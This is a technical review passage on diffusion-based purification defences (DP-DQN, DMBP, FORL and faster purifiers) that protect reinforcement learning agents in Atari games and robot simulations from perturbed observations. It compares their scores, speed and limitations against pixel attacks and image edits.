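An agent that maximised the average would step forward. DP-DQN compares the lowest values, 4 and 7, and waits.

This helps when the purifier erases real objects, but it can hurt when the purifier adds false ones. Suppose the purifier erases a real car in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent. An agent with a single purified frame would miss the car 10% of the time, while all four candidates would miss it in only one frame out of 10,000. If the purifier instead adds a false car in one run out of ten, at least one of the four candidates contains a false car in 34% of frames, and the agent may wait unnecessarily. In practice the four runs start from the same attacked frame, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

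The original rule's guarantee also no longer holds with the small belief set, because the agent considers only the four candidates that the purifier produces, and the true frame may not be among them. If an attack removes the car and every candidate shows an empty lane, the lowest value of "forward" is 10 and the agent moves the chicken into traffic.

### How the agent learns

Training starts from two finished parts: a diffusion model trained on frames from 30 clean games, and an ordinary DQN trained without attacks. DP-DQN copies the DQN's weights and trains for another million frames. Each step goes as follows:

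1. PGD searches within 1/255 of the true frame $s_t$ for the perturbed frame $\tilde{s}_t$ that leads the current policy to the worst action.
2. The purifier turns $\tilde{s}_t$ into the four candidates $M_t$.
3. The agent takes the action with the best worst case, or sometimes a random one in order to explore. It receives a reward $R_t$ and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$.
4. The purifier also processes the true frames $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, giving $\hat{s}_t$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$.
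5. The algorithm puts $\hat{s}_t$, $a_t$, $R_t$, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and $M_t$ into the replay buffer, a store of past experience, and updates the network on a random batch from it.

An ordinary DQN moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next frame and $Q'$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady. DP-DQN moves $Q(\hat{s},a)$ towards

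$$y = R + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M} Q'(m, a'),$$

or simply towards $R$ when the game has ended. In the Freeway example, with no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.99 \times 7 = 6.93$. An ordinary DQN with a clear view of an empty lane would use $0.99 \times 10 = 9.9$. The caution therefore affects the learned values as well as the choice of action. (The candidates in this target should belong to the frame after the action. The published pseudocode stores those for the frame before it, which may be a slip in the indices.)

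Step 4 purifies the true frames, even though nobody has attacked them, because the finished network will only receive the purifier's output. If the purifier always makes the ball slightly fainter, a network trained on original frames would first encounter the fainter ball during play. Sun and Zheng found that storing purified frames helped reduce this mismatch between training and play. They criticise SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN for a related mismatch, since both choose actions from true frames during training and from perturbed ones afterwards.

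For Pong, the whole procedure took 49.5 hours on one graphics card: 1.5 for the diffusion model, 18 for the ordinary DQN and 30 for the pessimistic training. That is about the same as WocaR-DQN (50 hours) and longer than SA-DQN (38). A team that already has a trained DQN would save the 18 hours.

### Scores under pixel attacks

The tests covered Pong and Freeway under three attacks, PGD, MinBest and PA-AD, at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 15/255, with ten games for each combination. DP-DQN-O uses the ordinary DDPM as its purifier, and DP-DQN-F uses the fast distilled one. The table gives the average scores without an attack and at the largest budget. It includes Radial-DQN, another defence that trains the policy to be robust, which adds a penalty for vulnerability to the training loss.

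| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD 15/255 | MinBest 15/255 | PA-AD 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | −20.8 | −21 | −20 |
| Pong | Radial-DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −19 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.3 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
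| Freeway | Radial-DQN | 33.4 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 28.9 |

In Pong, SA-DQN lost nearly every point under PA-AD at 15/255, scoring −20, while DP-DQN-O won nearly every point and scored 19.3. DP-DQN-O's scores varied little with the size of the attack, staying between 19.3 and 19.9 in Pong and between 28.3 and 29.2 in Freeway across all nine attacks.

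Comparing DP-DQN with DQN and SA-DQN, which score zero, overstates its advantage in Freeway. An agent that always moves forward, as WocaR-DQN does at this budget, earns about 21.6, so only the 12.4 points between that and 34 depend on seeing the cars. DP-DQN-O scores 28.8 under PA-AD, which preserves 7.2 of those points, or 58%.

At small attack budgets, the older methods are better. Radial-DQN scored a perfect 21 in Pong under every attack up to 3/255, and between 32.8 and 33.4 in Freeway. DP-DQN-O scored at most 19.9 and 29.2 under the same attacks. Sun and Zheng concede a small loss against SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN when the attack is weak or absent, but they report Radial-DQN, the strongest competitor in that range, only in their appendix. DP-DQN is thus the better choice if large pixel changes are a real possibility, but otherwise it takes a lot of computation for lower scores.

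Even without an attack, DP-DQN-O scores lower than DQN, by about one point in Pong and by 15% in Freeway (28.8 against 34). The authors suspect that no single fixed policy can be best both with and without an attack, and suggest adapting the policy to the attack it meets. The score would also fall if the agent waited unnecessarily, as in the example with the false car, or if the purifier blurred or misplaced cars. No experiment separates these possible causes. DP-DQN-F loses less in Freeway, scoring 31.2, which suggests that the purifier and its settings account for some of the difference.

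Each version used one trained policy against all the attacks, so the reported standard deviations measure variation between games but not between training runs. Frames from Pong and Freeway are also easy to purify because they have fixed backgrounds and few moving objects. An attack that takes the purifier into account could do more damage than one aimed at the policy alone.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues, a team that included both of DP-DQN's creators, used attacks that change the image's content to reduce DP-DQN's Pong score to about −21. The 2024 results covered only attacks that alter each pixel slightly, and they are still informative about those attacks.

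### Purification does nearly all the work

DP-DQN combines a purifier with a pessimistic policy, and Sun and Zheng also tested each without the other in Pong, under PA-AD at 15/255:

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism only | −21 | 0 |
| Purification only | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Both (DP-DQN-O) | 19.3 | 0.8 |

"Purification only" means an ordinary DQN that receives a single purified frame, with no pessimism or special training. It scores 39.8 points more than an unprotected DQN, compared with 40.3 more for DP-DQN-O. With ten games per agent, the 0.5-point difference has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could easily be chance. DP-DQN-O's scores also vary less, which might be a benefit of pessimism, but ten games are too few to be sure.

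The paper presents the table as evidence that both parts are important. That was true of BP-DQN, a related method from the same paper that tracks an agent's coordinates in a grid world. But the Pong results suggest that someone with a trained agent could get almost the same protection against this attack by placing a purifier in front of it, without retraining and with one purified frame per step instead of four.

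The score of −21 is limited evidence about pessimism alone, because the trained DP-DQN policy used in the test had learned only from purified frames. Instead of purified candidates, it received random frames from within the budget around the attacked frame, and these are at least as noisy as the attack. The failure shows that taking the worst case over noisy frames does not replace purifying them, but a policy trained on noisy frames might have done better.

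### Training in a poisoned environment

Standard DP-DQN training needs access to the true frames. Sun and Zheng also tried training DP-DQN-F in an environment already under attack. The diffusion model still learned from 30 clean games, but the policy trained in a version of Freeway where PGD altered the frames by up to 1/255. Because the true frames were unavailable, the replay buffer held purified versions of the attacked ones.

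Without an attack at test time, the resulting agent scored 29.4, compared with 31.2 after clean training. In eight of the nine attack conditions, it scored between 28.2 and 29.6, at most 3.2 points below the agent with clean training. The exception was PA-AD at 15/255, where the score fell from 28.9 to 23.6, only two points above what an agent earns by always moving forward. The agent had therefore lost most of the benefit of seeing the road.

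The result is encouraging for weak poisoning, but the attacker used only one method at the smallest budget, and the experiment did not include Pong, where an agent that ignores the ball can't fall back on a safe default. The only changes described are to what goes into the buffer, so the policy presumably still started from a DQN trained in a clean environment. Learning the game from attacked frames alone would be harder. The defence also needs the 30 clean games, because a diffusion model trained on altered frames would learn to treat the alterations as normal.

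### Speed, and what distillation costs

The full sampler makes DP-DQN slow. Sun and Zheng measured how many Pong frames each agent could process per second on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Agent | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR-DQN | 635 | 1.6 |
| SA-DQN | 502 | 2.0 |
| DP-DQN-F | 93 | 10.8 |
| DP-DQN-O | 6.6 | 152 |

None of the scores so far reflect this delay, because the simulated game pauses until the agent has chosen an action. A real Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose an action on every fourth frame, so they must make 15 decisions a second. DP-DQN-O, at 152 milliseconds per decision, would be too slow for that, but DP-DQN-F, at 10.8 milliseconds, would be fast enough. The survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts typical control loops in autonomous driving at 10 to 100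 decisions a second. DP-DQN-O is too slow even for 10, and DP-DQN-F nearly reaches 100, although a driving system would have to process larger colour images, perhaps on weaker hardware. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 2.1 metres while DP-DQN-O made one decision and 15 centimetres while DP-DQN-F did.

DP-DQN-F is fast because it uses progressive distillation, a method by Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho that halves the number of sampling steps in each round. The existing sampler, called the teacher, takes two steps to go from the noisy image $x_i$ to $x_{i-2}$. A new sampler, called the student, learns to do this in one step and becomes the teacher for the next round.

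The teacher has to be deterministic. If it added fresh noise at each step, one starting image would lead to many destinations, and a student trained to minimise squared error would learn their blurred average. A deterministic sampler estimates the clean image $\hat{x}$, works out what noise that estimate implies, and mixes the two again at the lower noise level $j$:

$$x_j = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_j}\,\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_j}\; \frac{x_i - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}\,\hat{x}}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}}.$$

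To find out what the student should learn, set $j = i-2$, insert the teacher's destination for $x_j$ and solve for $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{target}} = \frac{x_{i-2} - \rho\, x_i}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{i-2}} - \rho \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_{i-2}}{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}}.$$

A student that output this estimate exactly would reach the same point as the teacher. The student's output is never exact, and later rounds repeat the errors of earlier ones.

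For Pong, DP-DQN-F used samplers with 32, 64 or 128 steps and ran only the last one to four steps. Each step of a 64-step sampler replaces 16 of the original 1,024. If the sampler is fully deterministic, the four candidates can differ only through the noise added to the frame beforehand, so each candidate needs its own noise sample.

Distillation made play less stable in Pong. Under PGD at 15/255, DP-DQN-F averaged 18.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, while DP-DQN-O averaged 19.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under PA-AD at 1/255, the figures were 18.6 (2.5) and 19.9 (0.3). Sun and Zheng attribute this to the lower quality of the distilled model's images. In Freeway, however, DP-DQN-F had the higher average in every condition, so lower-quality images did not always lead to worse play. The Pong comparison may also overstate DP-DQN-F's performance, since its settings there varied with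 the attack.

### Faster purifiers since 2024

Much of the later work on fast purification comes from image classification, where the original procedure is even slower. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that DiffPure takes 5.5, 11.1 and 17.1 seconds to purify one ImageNet photograph at noise levels of $\tau^* = 0.05$, 0.10 and 0.15. Higher noise levels take longer because they require more reverse steps.

Consistency models remove that dependence. Picture the deterministic path that leads from a noisy image to a clean one. A consistency model is a function $f$ that returns the clean end of the path from any point on it:

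$$f(x_i, i) = f(x_j, j) \quad \text{for any two points on the same path.}$$

Training adjusts the network until it gives the same output for neighbouring points on the teacher's denoising path. The network must also return the clean image at the end of the path unchanged, so it learns to map every point on the path to that image. One evaluation of the network can then replace the entire reverse process.

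This creates a problem for purification, because the path that starts from an attacked image leads back to the attacked image. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, change the training paths to solve it. They work on $z$, a compressed representation of the image, and add an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ to the usual Gaussian noise:

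$$z_i^* = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\,(\epsilon + \delta).$$

As the noise level falls to zero, $\delta$ disappears along with the noise, so the network learns to remove both. An outline drawing computed from the received image guides the result and helps preserve shapes. Purifying an ImageNet photograph takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 11 for DiffPure on the same hardware. Under a standard set of attacks at 4/255, a classifier was right 74.2% of the time behind the one-step purifier and 73.0% of the time behind DiffPure.

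This network gains speed but loses some generality, because it trains on perturbations computed against a particular classifier, whereas DiffPure learns from clean images alone. It still protected other classifiers, with accuracies between 71.6% and 77.8% at 4/255. Under a purifier-aware attack at 8/255, accuracy for the original type of classifier was 59.0%, compared with 53.8% for DiffPure. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use a similar approach but phase out the perturbation differently, and report about 0.2 seconds per image.

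Reducing the number of steps without such retraining can weaken the defence considerably. *VideoPure* (2025) compared two versions of DiffPure on video clips, again on an RTX 3090. The ordinary random sampler took 37.8 seconds per clip and achieved an average defence score of 70.6%, while a faster deterministic sampler took 3.0 seconds but scored only 49.8%. The paper's own method, designed for video, scored higher than both, at 82.3%, and took 8.5 seconds.

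An agent's frames can be much smaller than these photographs, which makes them faster to process. Sun and colleagues generate false 84 × 84 game frames for their attack, and a five-step sampler reduced the time per frame from about 5 seconds to 0.2. Some of that time is spent steering the image towards one that misleads the agent, which a purifier wouldn't need to do. But the PGD, MinBest and PA-AD attacks each take about 0.02 seconds per frame on the same type of card, far less than DP-DQN-O takes to clean one.

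*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places a restoration network, instead of a diffusion model, in front of an existing type of agent. For each frame, the network chooses one of several specialised decoders, which repairs the image in a single pass. In simulation, it also blanks out the background and keeps the agent and the objects relevant to the task. The version for 84 × 84 frames has 4.9 million parameters, which is small for an image model.

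On simulated control tasks with changing rain, blur, noise and compression, the restorer raised an agent's average return from 562 to 730, compared with 769 on clean images. On a real robot arm, it raised the success rate under motion blur or dim light from at most 10% to between 75% and 95%, with 20 attempts per task and condition. Fang and colleagues had to train it on pairs of clean and damaged frames, whereas a diffusion purifier needs only clean ones. On six kinds of damage that the restorer had not been trained on, the agent kept between 70% and 97% of its clean return. Restoration can therefore be light enough for a working robot, but none of this damage was designed to make the policy fail, so these results don't show how well such a network would defend against an attacker.

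## Using earlier frames to reconstruct the present one

The purifiers described so far process each frame on its own. If noise or an attack makes it unclear whether the ball is in a certain place, they can only rely on how often clean frames have a ball there. A history-conditioned purifier also uses earlier frames and the agent's actions to predict where objects should be now.

The earlier example of a single pixel shows how much this can help. With ball and background equally likely beforehand, a received value of 0.84 led a sampling purifier to draw the ball in only 55% of runs at $\sigma = 1$. Suppose that in the last few frames the ball was heading straight for this pixel, so that a history-conditioned model gives "ball" a prior probability of 95%. With the same weights as before, Bayes' rule now gives

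$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.9982}{0.95 \times 0.9982 + 0.05 \times 0.8148} \approx 0.959,$$

and the purifier draws the ball in 96% of runs. Actions supply the same kind of information about whatever the agent controls. If the agent has just moved its paddle up, the paddle should be a little higher than it was one frame ago.

### How DMBP works

*DMBP* (2024), by Yang and Xu, presents the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor, a history-conditioned purifier for offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent trains on a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment, so it can't practise against an attacker. Yang and Xu therefore leave the policy unchanged and clean its input.

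DMBP was built to take in a short list of numbers describing a simulated robot, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, rather than images. For the one-legged "hopper", the list has 11 numbers. Below, $s_t$ is the true list, $\tilde{s}_t$ is the received one and $\hat{s}_t$ is DMBP's estimate.

The noise-estimating network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy current state, the noise level $i$, the agent's last action $a_{t-1}$, and the history $h_{t-1}$, which consists of DMBP's own last four estimates. A U-Net, a type of convolutional network common in image processing, first extracts information from the history and the noisy state. A smaller, fully connected network then combines the result with the noisy state, the last action, and the latest estimate $\hat{s}_{t-1}$, which is included again because it is more relevant to the present than older ones. Yang and Xu found that feeding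 all the inputs directly into one network led to poor noise estimates.

At test time, one denoising pass works as follows:

1. DMBP scales the received state to match a chosen noise level $k$, without adding any noise: $x_k = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_k}\,\tilde{s}_t$.
2. For $i = k, \dots, 1$, it takes the ordinary DDPM reverse step from $x_i$ to $x_{i-1}$, with $\epsilon_\theta(x_i, a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, i)$ as the noise estimate. The last step adds no fresh noise.
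3. It runs this process 50 times in parallel and averages the results to get $\hat{s}_t$.
4. The policy chooses $a_t$ from $\hat{s}_t$, and both enter the history for the next pass.

DMBP's noise schedule has only ten levels, far fewer than an ordinary DDPM's. In the published settings, the noise at the tenth level has a standard deviation of about 0.16. DMBP doesn't need higher levels because it never has to create a state from pure noise.

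Averaging 50 results is meant to keep a stray sample from reaching the policy. This works well when the samples cluster around one answer, but if two answers are plausible, the average can fall between them, as it did for the pixel that came out grey. DP-DQN avoids this by keeping its four candidates separate. Particle filters, which track many candidate states over time, avoid it in the same way.

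### How errors accumulate

Each estimate depends on earlier estimates, so a mistake at one step can affect the next. A simple made-up tracker shows when this matters. It follows an object that moves a known distance $v$ per step, and gives the prediction a weight of 0.8 and the received position a weight of 0.2:

$$\hat{s}_t = 0.8\,(\hat{s}_{t-1} + v) + 0.2\,\tilde{s}_t.$$

If $n_t$ is the error in the received position, the error in the estimate is $e_t = 0.8\,e_{t-1} + 0.2\,n_t$. When the received errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the estimate's error settles at $\sigma/3$, so the history removes two thirds of the noise. The error from a single bad estimate also fades, with 11% of it left after ten steps.

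Errors can build up, however, if the prediction magnifies them. A hopping robot that leans slightly too far forward will soon lean much further, so a small mistake about its angle now becomes a larger one later. If the prediction enlarges errors by 30% per step, the 0.8 in the error formula becomes $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$, which is above 1, so errors grow until the estimates are useless.

Ordinary training makes this more likely. It would give the network the true history from the recordings, which is always right, and the network would learn to rely on it. During play the network receives its own imperfect estimates instead. Yang and Xu's main contribution is a training loss that lets the network practise with its own output:

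$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|\epsilon_\theta(x_{t,i}, a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, i) - \epsilon_t\|^2 + \sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1} \|\epsilon_\theta(x_{m,i}, a_{m-1}, \breve{h}_{m-1}, i) - \epsilon_m\|^2 \,\Big].$$

Here $x_{m,i} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}\,s_m + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\,\epsilon_m$ is the true state at step $m$ with noise added. The first term is the ordinary loss, with a true history $h_{t-1}$. In the remaining terms, the history $\breve{h}_{m-1}$ contains the network's reconstructions in place of every true state from step $t$ onwards:

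$$\breve{s}_m = \frac{x_{m,i} - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_i}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_{m,i}, a_{m-1}, \breve{h}_{m-1}, i)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_i}}.$$

For the hopper, $M$ is 6. The network denoises the first state of a sequence using the four true states before it, the next using three true states and one reconstruction, and so on. For the last two states, the history consists entirely of reconstructions, as it does during play. Yang and Xu call the loss non-Markovian because it covers several steps at once.

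This still only approximates play. Each training reconstruction comes from a single calculation, whereas play uses the average of 50 full passes. Training also uses Gaussian noise, but an attacker's changes don't have to be Gaussian.

Yang and Xu tested the loss on the hopper with recordings of an expert, where errors accumulate especially easily. With $M = 1$, which leaves only the ordinary term, the agent's scores under noise worsened as training went on. Larger values of $M$ prevented this, but values above 6 brought no further gain. The best value depends on the robot, and Yang and Xu use 2 for the running "halfcheetah" and 4 for the two-legged "walker2d".

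### Results on state vectors

The main tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Yang and Xu trained five existing offline algorithms on it and ran each with and without the same DMBP processing the policy's input. They took five random checkpoints per algorithm and tested each checkpoint 20 times.

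The table shows the results for one of the five, Diffusion QL, whose policy is a diffusion model. "Expert" recordings come from a fully trained agent, and "replay" recordings from an agent that was still learning. For Gaussian noise, the noise scale is the standard deviation. For the maximum action difference (MAD) attack, it is the largest change allowed to any one number, and the attack searches within that limit for the change that most alters the policy's action.

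| Robot and recordings | Noise scale | Clean | Gaussian | Gaussian + DMBP | MAD | MAD + DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, expert | 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.8 | 75.2 | 4.3 | 62.9 |
| Halfcheetah, replay | 0.10 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 | 22.3 | 34.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 104.9 | 38.2 | 84.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 | 9.9 | 38.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 | 36.6 | 88.2 |
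| Walker2d, replay | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 | 7.2 | 66.1 |

Against Gaussian noise, DMBP restores most of the clean score in every row. It does less well when the noise is stronger and the recordings contain only expert behaviour. For example, the halfcheetah with expert recordings scores only 39.8 at a noise scale of 0.10. This is probably because experts rarely stumble, so DMBP learns little from their recordings about the states that follow a mistake.

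The MAD results are weaker and more uneven, and DMBP makes no difference for the hopper with expert recordings. Under a related attack that searches for the lowest Q-value, DMBP lowered that hopper's score from 66.7 to 59.2. The standard deviations in these tests are often above 20 points, so small differences mean little, but the gap between results under random noise and under deliberate attack is too large and regular to be chance.

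The attacks were also fairly mild. At each step, Yang and Xu drew 20 random changes within the limit and kept the most damaging one. When DMBP was in use, they denoised all 20 before choosing, so the attack took the purifier into account. But trying 20 random changes is a much weaker search than following a gradient, as PGD does.

One of the five algorithms, RORL, already trains its policy to be smooth. Under Gaussian noise of 0.15, it scored 89.4 alone and 89.0 with DMBP on walker2d with replay recordings, but on hopper with replay recordings, DMBP raised its score from 51.1 to 104.2. A purifier can therefore help a policy that is already somewhat robust, but it doesn't always.

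DMBP can also fill in missing numbers, for example when a sensor has failed. At each noise level, it adds noise to the working sensors' readings and generates the missing values through the reverse process. It then adds a little noise to the combined state and repeats the step so that the measured and generated values are consistent with each other. This uses 100 noise levels instead of ten. With one to five numbers missing, agents trained on replay recordings lost little of their normal score. The procedure requires a list of which numbers are missing, which is easier to get when a sensor is dead than when an attacker has replaced a reading with a plausible false one.

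All of this depends on clean recordings, but real datasets from sensors or people often contain errors, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADG*. *ADG*, by a team that includes both of DMBP's creators, tries to recover such datasets before an agent learns from them.

### DMBP on images

Sun and colleagues applied DMBP to image-based agents in 2025, with a history of four frames. In one set of tests, they used it to process frames before they reached policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of picking the action with the highest Q-value. In Pong, PGD reduced the unprotected policy's score from 21.0 to −21.0, and DMBP brought it back to 20.8. In Highway, a driving simulation with continuous controls, the MAD attack reduced the score from 23.3 to 2.7, and DMBP raised it to 16.8, recovering 68% of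 the loss. Without an attack, DMBP did not change the score in Pong and lowered it by 0.8 points in Highway, far less than the variation between runs.

The Pong result is less impressive than it looks because PGD's budget was only 1/255. SA-DQN withstands PGD at that budget without any purifier, and DP-DQN, which uses no history, withstands PGD at a far larger budget. The experiment shows that DMBP's approach carries over from inputs of 11 numbers to inputs of thousands of pixels, but Sun and colleagues did not run the same purifier without history, so we can't tell whether the history helped. A single frame usually contains enough information to handle small pixel changes. History should matter more when an attack or an obstruction hides something completely. DMBP also copes with blur and slight rotation, but not with attacks that change the image's content. Later sections cover both kinds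 of attack.

### Persistent offsets and the first state

Noise that changes from step to step is the easiest kind for a history-conditioned model to remove, because the errors partly cancel. A constant sensor error doesn't cancel. If every position the simple tracker receives is too high by $b$, the error in its estimate follows $e_t = 0.8\,e_{t-1} + 0.2\,b$. Starting from a correct estimate, the error is $0.2b$ after one step, $0.36b$ after two and $0.89b$ after ten, and it approaches $b$. The history only delays the error, and it provides no delay if the first estimate already contains the offset.

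Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, studied this problem with simulated robots that again receive lists of numbers. The agent observes $o_t = s_t + b$, where $s_t$ is the true state and $b$ is an unknown offset that stays the same throughout each episode. The agent can't work out $b$ from a single observation, because any offset is consistent with some true state. In their tests, the offset varied between episodes according to real-world time series, as a sensor's error might if it drifted between calibrations.

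They report that DMBP relies on a correct initial state and does badly without one. This agrees with Yang and Xu's own derivation, which assumes the agent knows the first state perfectly. Yang and Xu also began masking only at the second step in their tests with missing numbers.

To give DMBP a fairer chance, Ada and colleagues used a general time-series model to forecast the offset from those of past episodes. They subtracted this forecast before applying DMBP, which then had to remove only the remaining offset. The table compares this combination with their own method, FORL. All results use the Diffusion QL policy, and each score averages five sets of offsets with five random seeds each.

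| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast + DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Point in a large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |
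| Average | 11.4 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 48.8 |

Adding DMBP to the forecast raises the score by 0.7 points on average but lowers it in four of the six tasks. FORL scores 21.9 points higher than the forecast alone on average. The policy does not explain this difference, since with RORL in the large point maze, the forecast alone scored 21.6, the forecast with DMBP scored 18.4, and FORL scored 71.9.

These figures may overstate how well DMBP would work in practice. Someone has to set its starting level $k$ by hand to suit the type and strength of the noise. Ada and colleagues tried several settings for each environment and reported the one that scored best in the test, whereas a working agent would have to choose a setting without seeing the results. The best setting corresponded to a noise scale ten times larger in the small maze (0.5) than in the kitchen (0.05).

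FORL does better because its diffusion model never uses the received state itself. It uses only the agent's actions and the changes from one observation to the next, and a constant offset cancels out of those changes:

$$o_t - o_{t-1} = (s_t + b) - (s_{t-1} + b) = s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

If the agent moves north for three steps and then stops, it must have started three steps south of a wall. Several places in the maze usually fit, so the model generates many candidates. For each coordinate, FORL then picks the forecast value closest to any candidate.

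The method can only forecast if past offsets eventually become known, and Ada and colleagues name its restriction to additive errors as the main limitation. It is also not designed for an attacker, who can stop the offset from cancelling by changing it at every step. Its success still shows that the history contained useful information that DMBP failed to extract. The closest equivalent for an image-based agent would be a camera knocked slightly out of line, which shifts every frame by the same amount and leaves the motion between frames almost unchanged.

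### When the history is false

A prediction from earlier frames is only as good as those frames. In the pixel example, suppose that an attacker has erased the ball from the last few frames and the purifier has not restored it. The model now gives "ball" a prior probability of 5% instead of 95%. The attacker then stops, or makes only a small change, and the pixel again arrives as 0.84. At $\sigma = 1$, the probability that the purifier draws the ball is

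$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9982}{0.05 \times 0.9982 + 0.95 \times 0.8148} \approx 0.06.$$

Without history, it would have been 55%. The purifier now removes a real ball because its earlier output makes a ball at this spot seem unlikely.

At $\sigma = 0.2$, the same false history does little harm. The purifier draws the ball 89% of the time, because with less noise the received frame outweighs the history. A designer can't get the full benefit of a history without the risk, because a true history helps most when the noise is heavy or the frame is badly damaged, which is also when a false one does the most damage.

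DMBP's history covers only four steps, but a false state can affect its estimates for longer than that. Each estimate in the history was partly based on the estimates before it, so an error can be passed along indefinitely. The training loss prepares the network for the small errors that remain after it removes random noise, but not for a history in which the ball has vanished or a car has moved to another lane.

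The agent's actions offer some protection, because an attacker who can alter only the frames can't alter the agent's record of what it did. If an agent playing Pong moved its paddle up and the next frame shows the paddle lower down, something is wrong. But this check works only for the paddle. Until the ball reaches the paddle, its path doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the record can't be used to detect a false path.

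One of Sun and colleagues' attacks exploits this weakness. It generates each false frame to follow from those already sent, so the current frame is consistent with the history. In their driving example, the car is still approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it, but the agent receives frames in which the car has already passed the crossing and is driving on. A history-conditioned purifier would predict more empty road, which is what the next false frame shows.

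## Which image changes can be undone: blur, rotation, occlusion and unfamiliar scenes

Whether a purifier can undo an image change depends mainly on whether the frame still contains what the agent needs to make its decision, and on whether the purifier's training frames contained similar content. Tilting a camera slightly changes far more of the frame than a pixel attack does, but every object is still in the picture. A drop of water on the lens may change only a small area but hide the one object that matters to the decision.

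### Brightness, blur, tilt and shift

Korkmaz showed that ordinary image edits can defeat game-playing agents, even when the attacker knows nothing about the policy. The edits change brightness and contrast, or blur, rotate or shift the frame. Sun and colleagues tested DMBP against them in Pong and Freeway, using a diffusion model trained only on clean frames. Without an attack, a DQN scores 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

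| Edit | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

In Pong, DMBP turns heavy defeats into clear wins under all four edits. SA-DQN handles only the change in brightness and contrast. It is trained to withstand tiny changes to each pixel, but a one-pixel shift changes the pixels at the edge of the ball by the full difference between ball and background.

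The gains in Freeway are weaker. DMBP recovers 94% of the points the DQN loses to blur, but only 38% of those lost to brightness and contrast, 15% to the shift and 13% to rotation.

Rotation and shift may be harder to undo because they move objects to places where those objects could be in a clean frame. Rotating an 84 × 84 frame by one degree about its centre moves a point at the middle of an edge by $42 \times \sin 1° \approx 0.7$ pixels. Pong's fixed lines never appear in the shifted position in clean frames, so the purifier should tend to move them back, but a ball one pixel too far left looks like any other ball. Only the displaced background or the earlier frames could reveal the error, and the earlier frames help little if the attack has shifted them too, as with the constant sensor offset in the previous section. Small errors of this kind matter less in Pong because the paddle is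 several pixels tall and the image change moves it along with the ball.

DP-DQN scored 27.2 in Freeway under the one-degree rotation and 26.8 under the one-pixel shift. These scores are close to DMBP's, although the two defences use different policies. Sun and colleagues also found that the rotation changed DP-DQN's action in 26.9% of steps and the shift in 22.1%, compared with 3% to 10% for PGD, MinBest and PA-AD. The purifier therefore undid much less of the rotation than one would infer from the score, and many of the wrong actions did not lower it.

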